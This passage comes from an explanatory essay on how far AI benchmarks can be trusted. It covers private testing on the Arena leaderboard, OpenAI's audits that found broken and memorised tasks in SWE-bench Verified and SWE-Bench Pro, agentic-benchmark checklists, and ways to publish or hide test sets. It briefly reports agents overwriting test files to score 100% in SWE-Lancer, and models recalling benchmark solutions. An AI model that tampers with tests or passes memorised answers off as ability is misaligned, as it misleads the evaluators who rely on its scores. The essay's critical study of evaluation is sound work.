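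The paper's evidence on retired models is weaker. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of open-source models but also 80% of proprietary ones, so the difference in treatment is modest. Retirement can distort ratings because visitors' questions change over time and a retired model keeps its results from earlier questions. The researchers simulated four models with different strengths on two types of task, and retiring one of them halfway through changed the final order. However, they chose the win rates themselves, and with only four models, each one strongly affects the others' ratings.

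### How the Arena's rules changed

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was secret. LMArena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. But it also promised to add an explicit statement that developers may test several versions, which the earlier policy evidently hadn't made clear. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* contained the statement by mid-2025.

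Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out the rules as of October 2026, follows only one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions | Developers receive the scores of unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model |
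| Limit the number of private versions | No limit except the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Two other changes reduce the harm from private testing. If a developer tests a model privately and then releases it, the Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Suppose a model's rating is 15 points too high after 1,000 private votes. Adding 2,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about 5 points, and discarding the private votes would remove it. Developers that want a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem.

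The rules on sharing data have become vaguer. In 2025 the operators promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. Their current policy refers only to "a fraction of the data collected from the platform", which may or may not include all the votes.

The Arena has also become a business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The companies it ranks are the obvious customers, so independent access to the votes matters more than it did when the Arena was an academic project.

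### What auditors found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. It then changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works.

Some tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had three hired programmers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a more reliable version of the benchmark, and model developers soon reported scores on it with every major release.

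In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a new function to be called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
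- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three problems at once. The task described one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, which are the most likely to be faulty. Those 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. That is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, gives as its earlier estimate in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

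If nobody could solve those 82 tasks honestly, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so there was little room left for real improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had memorized solutions. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, roughly as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Some of those solutions may have been good guesses, and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, but a gain of that size is still weak evidence that models have improved.

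OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to look for signs of memorisation. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini returned the description and the exact code change, including the line numbers. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI had a second model check for this.

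This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. The audit doesn't quite establish OpenAI's further conclusion, that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvements in programming. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can work out how much memorisation raised the scores.

### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI's tests had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory.

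In July, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in a similar way and judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. The Decoder describes one in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. Programmers on real projects had written the tests to check one particular change, so the tests were often too strict for judging other solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. This time it named no replacement and called on others to build new benchmarks.

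The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the others would score only 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least about 75 of the broken ones. The rise in scores doesn't show whether the model guessed what the tests required, remembered the original solutions, or passed because some of the faults were too small to stop a good programmer.

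OpenAI sells models that compete on these two benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But it had created one and recommended the other, and it reported contamination in its own model as well as in its rivals'. Others can also easily confirm the specific faults, because the tasks are public.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that no leaderboard should be trusted without an "audit trail" containing audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful. If two models are 3 points apart on all 500 tasks but tied on the tasks without known faults, the difference probably has little to do with programming skill.

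### A checklist for benchmark makers

An audit trail resembles a reproducibility checklist, except that the people who answer for it are those who set the test. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues wrote such a checklist in 2025, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It covers benchmarks for agents, which are harder to grade than multiple-choice tests because an agent can complete a task in many ways. Its questions fall under three headings:

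- **Task validity:** Can an agent complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested? A task fails if it is impossible or if there is a shortcut.
- **Outcome validity:** Does a passing grade mean that the agent really completed the task?
- **Reporting:** Do the benchmark's makers disclose its known faults and the uncertainty of its scores?

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity.

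In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. In some of these tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The right response is to refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing also passes this check.

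In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any work. KernelBench, a benchmark of writing fast programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input.

The checklist paper also criticised SWE-bench Verified, but for having too few tests, which lets wrong solutions pass. OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions. A benchmark can have both faults, and because they push scores in opposite directions, it is unclear whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

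Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that several of them had helped to build, and reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. This is encouraging, but they based the checklist partly on previously reported problems, so it was bound to detect some of them. No one has compared benchmarks built using the checklist with similar ones built without it.

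The exercise worked partly because outsiders did the checking. τ-bench's developers presumably believed that a passing grade meant success, so they would probably have said so if they had filled in the form themselves. In the trial at *BMJ Open*, manuscripts improved more when someone compared the form with the text, which suggests that outside checking helps with papers too.

### Does the score measure the ability?

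People can draw the wrong conclusion from a benchmark's scores even when its tasks are fair, its answers are correct and its test data hasn't leaked. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made this criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021).

Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can show progress towards general visual or linguistic understanding. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, which researchers treated as measures of such progress. Any dataset is finite, and particular people assembled it from whatever sources were convenient. There is also no agreed list of the tasks that make up "understanding", so nobody can say whether a benchmark represents it fairly. Raji and colleagues recommend that benchmarks test specific, clearly described tasks, and that researchers also use other methods, such as studying a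 model's errors.

A combined benchmark score can miss differences that matter to users. Combining many benchmarks is still reasonable, because models that do well on one tend to do well on others, which suggests that the scores reflect some shared ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

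This shows that equal scores on a broad index are a poor guide to how two models will do on a particular job. The index isn't necessarily wrong, since the tasks came from a single research organisation and another employer might have found a smaller gap or the opposite order.

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a systematic review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. About half of the benchmarks tried to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition of it.

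The review also describes how a test can accidentally measure more than it was meant to. If a logic puzzle requires the answer in a complicated format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is. Passing a multiple-choice medical exam also doesn't show that a model can treat patients.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and, like Zhu and colleagues, offer a checklist. Bean and colleagues' percentages, like documentation rates, don't show whether a benchmark is a good test, because a paper may test reasoning well without defining it, or badly despite an excellent definition. Judging the test requires comparing its scores with independent evidence of the ability, as Epoch AI did.

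The Arena ranks language models by which answers its visitors like, and those visitors aren't typical of everyone who uses language models. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Voters also have biases unrelated to the quality of the answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators found in 2026 that votes in one type of head-to-head comparison favoured the answer on the left. Votes also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The operators now correct for both biases.

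The operators have also had to redefine some of their newer scores. One was meant to measure how well an agent follows a user's guidance, but it counted how often the agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. An agent that made many mistakes therefore had many chances to earn credit, while one that was right the first time earned none. In September 2026, the operators changed the formula to count every turn they could judge. They found the fault because they understood what the score was for, which they could not have learned from checks for leaks or overfitting.

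### Publish the test or hide it?

Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks, tests and solutions were public, but this also meant that models could learn the solutions. Developers can train on any public test, deliberately or not. Organisers can prevent this by hiding the test, but then everyone else has to trust that its questions are fair and its answers correct.

A partial solution is to publish the test in a form that is hard to train on by accident. OpenAI suggests putting the files behind a password or adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for when they clean their training data. A canary string helps only against honest mistakes, because a developer can ignore it. It also fails when someone copies a question to another website without the string.

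Organisers can instead keep the test private, as the SEAL leaderboards and ARC-AGI do with questions written by people. But they still have to send the questions to the owners of commercial models, as Scale AI did with GSM1k. Sculley and colleagues point out that organisers then depend on those companies not to keep the questions, and on everyone who handles the data not to make a mistake. Hidden data can also leak in unexpected ways. In a Kaggle competition on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described and graphed the test data, and used it to their advantage.

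Some organisers publish part of the test. In FACTS Grounding, which checks whether models stick to a given document, half of the questions are public and half are private. Outsiders can inspect the public half, and comparing the two scores can reveal contamination. Suppose each half has 400 randomly assigned questions, and a model scores 80% on the public half and 70% on the private one. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 3 points, so a gap of 10 suggests that the public questions were in the training data or that the developers had seen them. If both halves have leaked, however, there will be no gap.

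A refreshed test replaces its questions regularly. LiveBench draws new questions from sources such as recent news articles and papers, withholds the latest ones, and releases older ones for inspection. The difficulty may change with the questions. If a model scores 62% in March and its successor scores 58% in April, the successor may be worse or the April questions may be harder. Running the March model on the April questions would help distinguish the two, as was done with TREC's frozen systems. The organisers also need a steady supply of new material, which many subjects don't have.

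A one-time test, such as a round of CASP or the Konwinski Prize, protects best against leaks. After it ends, the organisers can publish everything, so outsiders can look for errors and recalculate the ranking.

| Type of test | Who can check the questions | Main risk | Can later models be compared with earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | Anyone, at any time | Models train on it | Yes, until it leaks |
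| Private and fixed | Only the organisers and people they choose | Undetected errors, or leaks through the companies tested | Yes, as long as it stays secret |
| Refreshed | Anyone, once the organisers release old questions | Changes in difficulty | Only if old models take the new test |
| One-time | Anyone, after the contest | Leaks during the contest | No, unless the organisers repeat it with old models |

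The one-time tests that Sculley and colleagues prefer are the sensible choice for deciding which of today's models is best. A private or refreshed test is more useful for checking whether a new training method improves on one from last year, because both methods need to be evaluated on the same test.

Private tests can also be audited. The organisers could let independent experts inspect a random sample of questions and publish the share that are faulty. They could also publish a hash of the whole test in advance, so that anyone who later sees the questions can confirm they weren't changed. Neither step gives developers anything to train on. An audit like OpenAI's could have been done this way, since it relied on a few experienced engineers reading each task closely and didn't require the tasks to be public.
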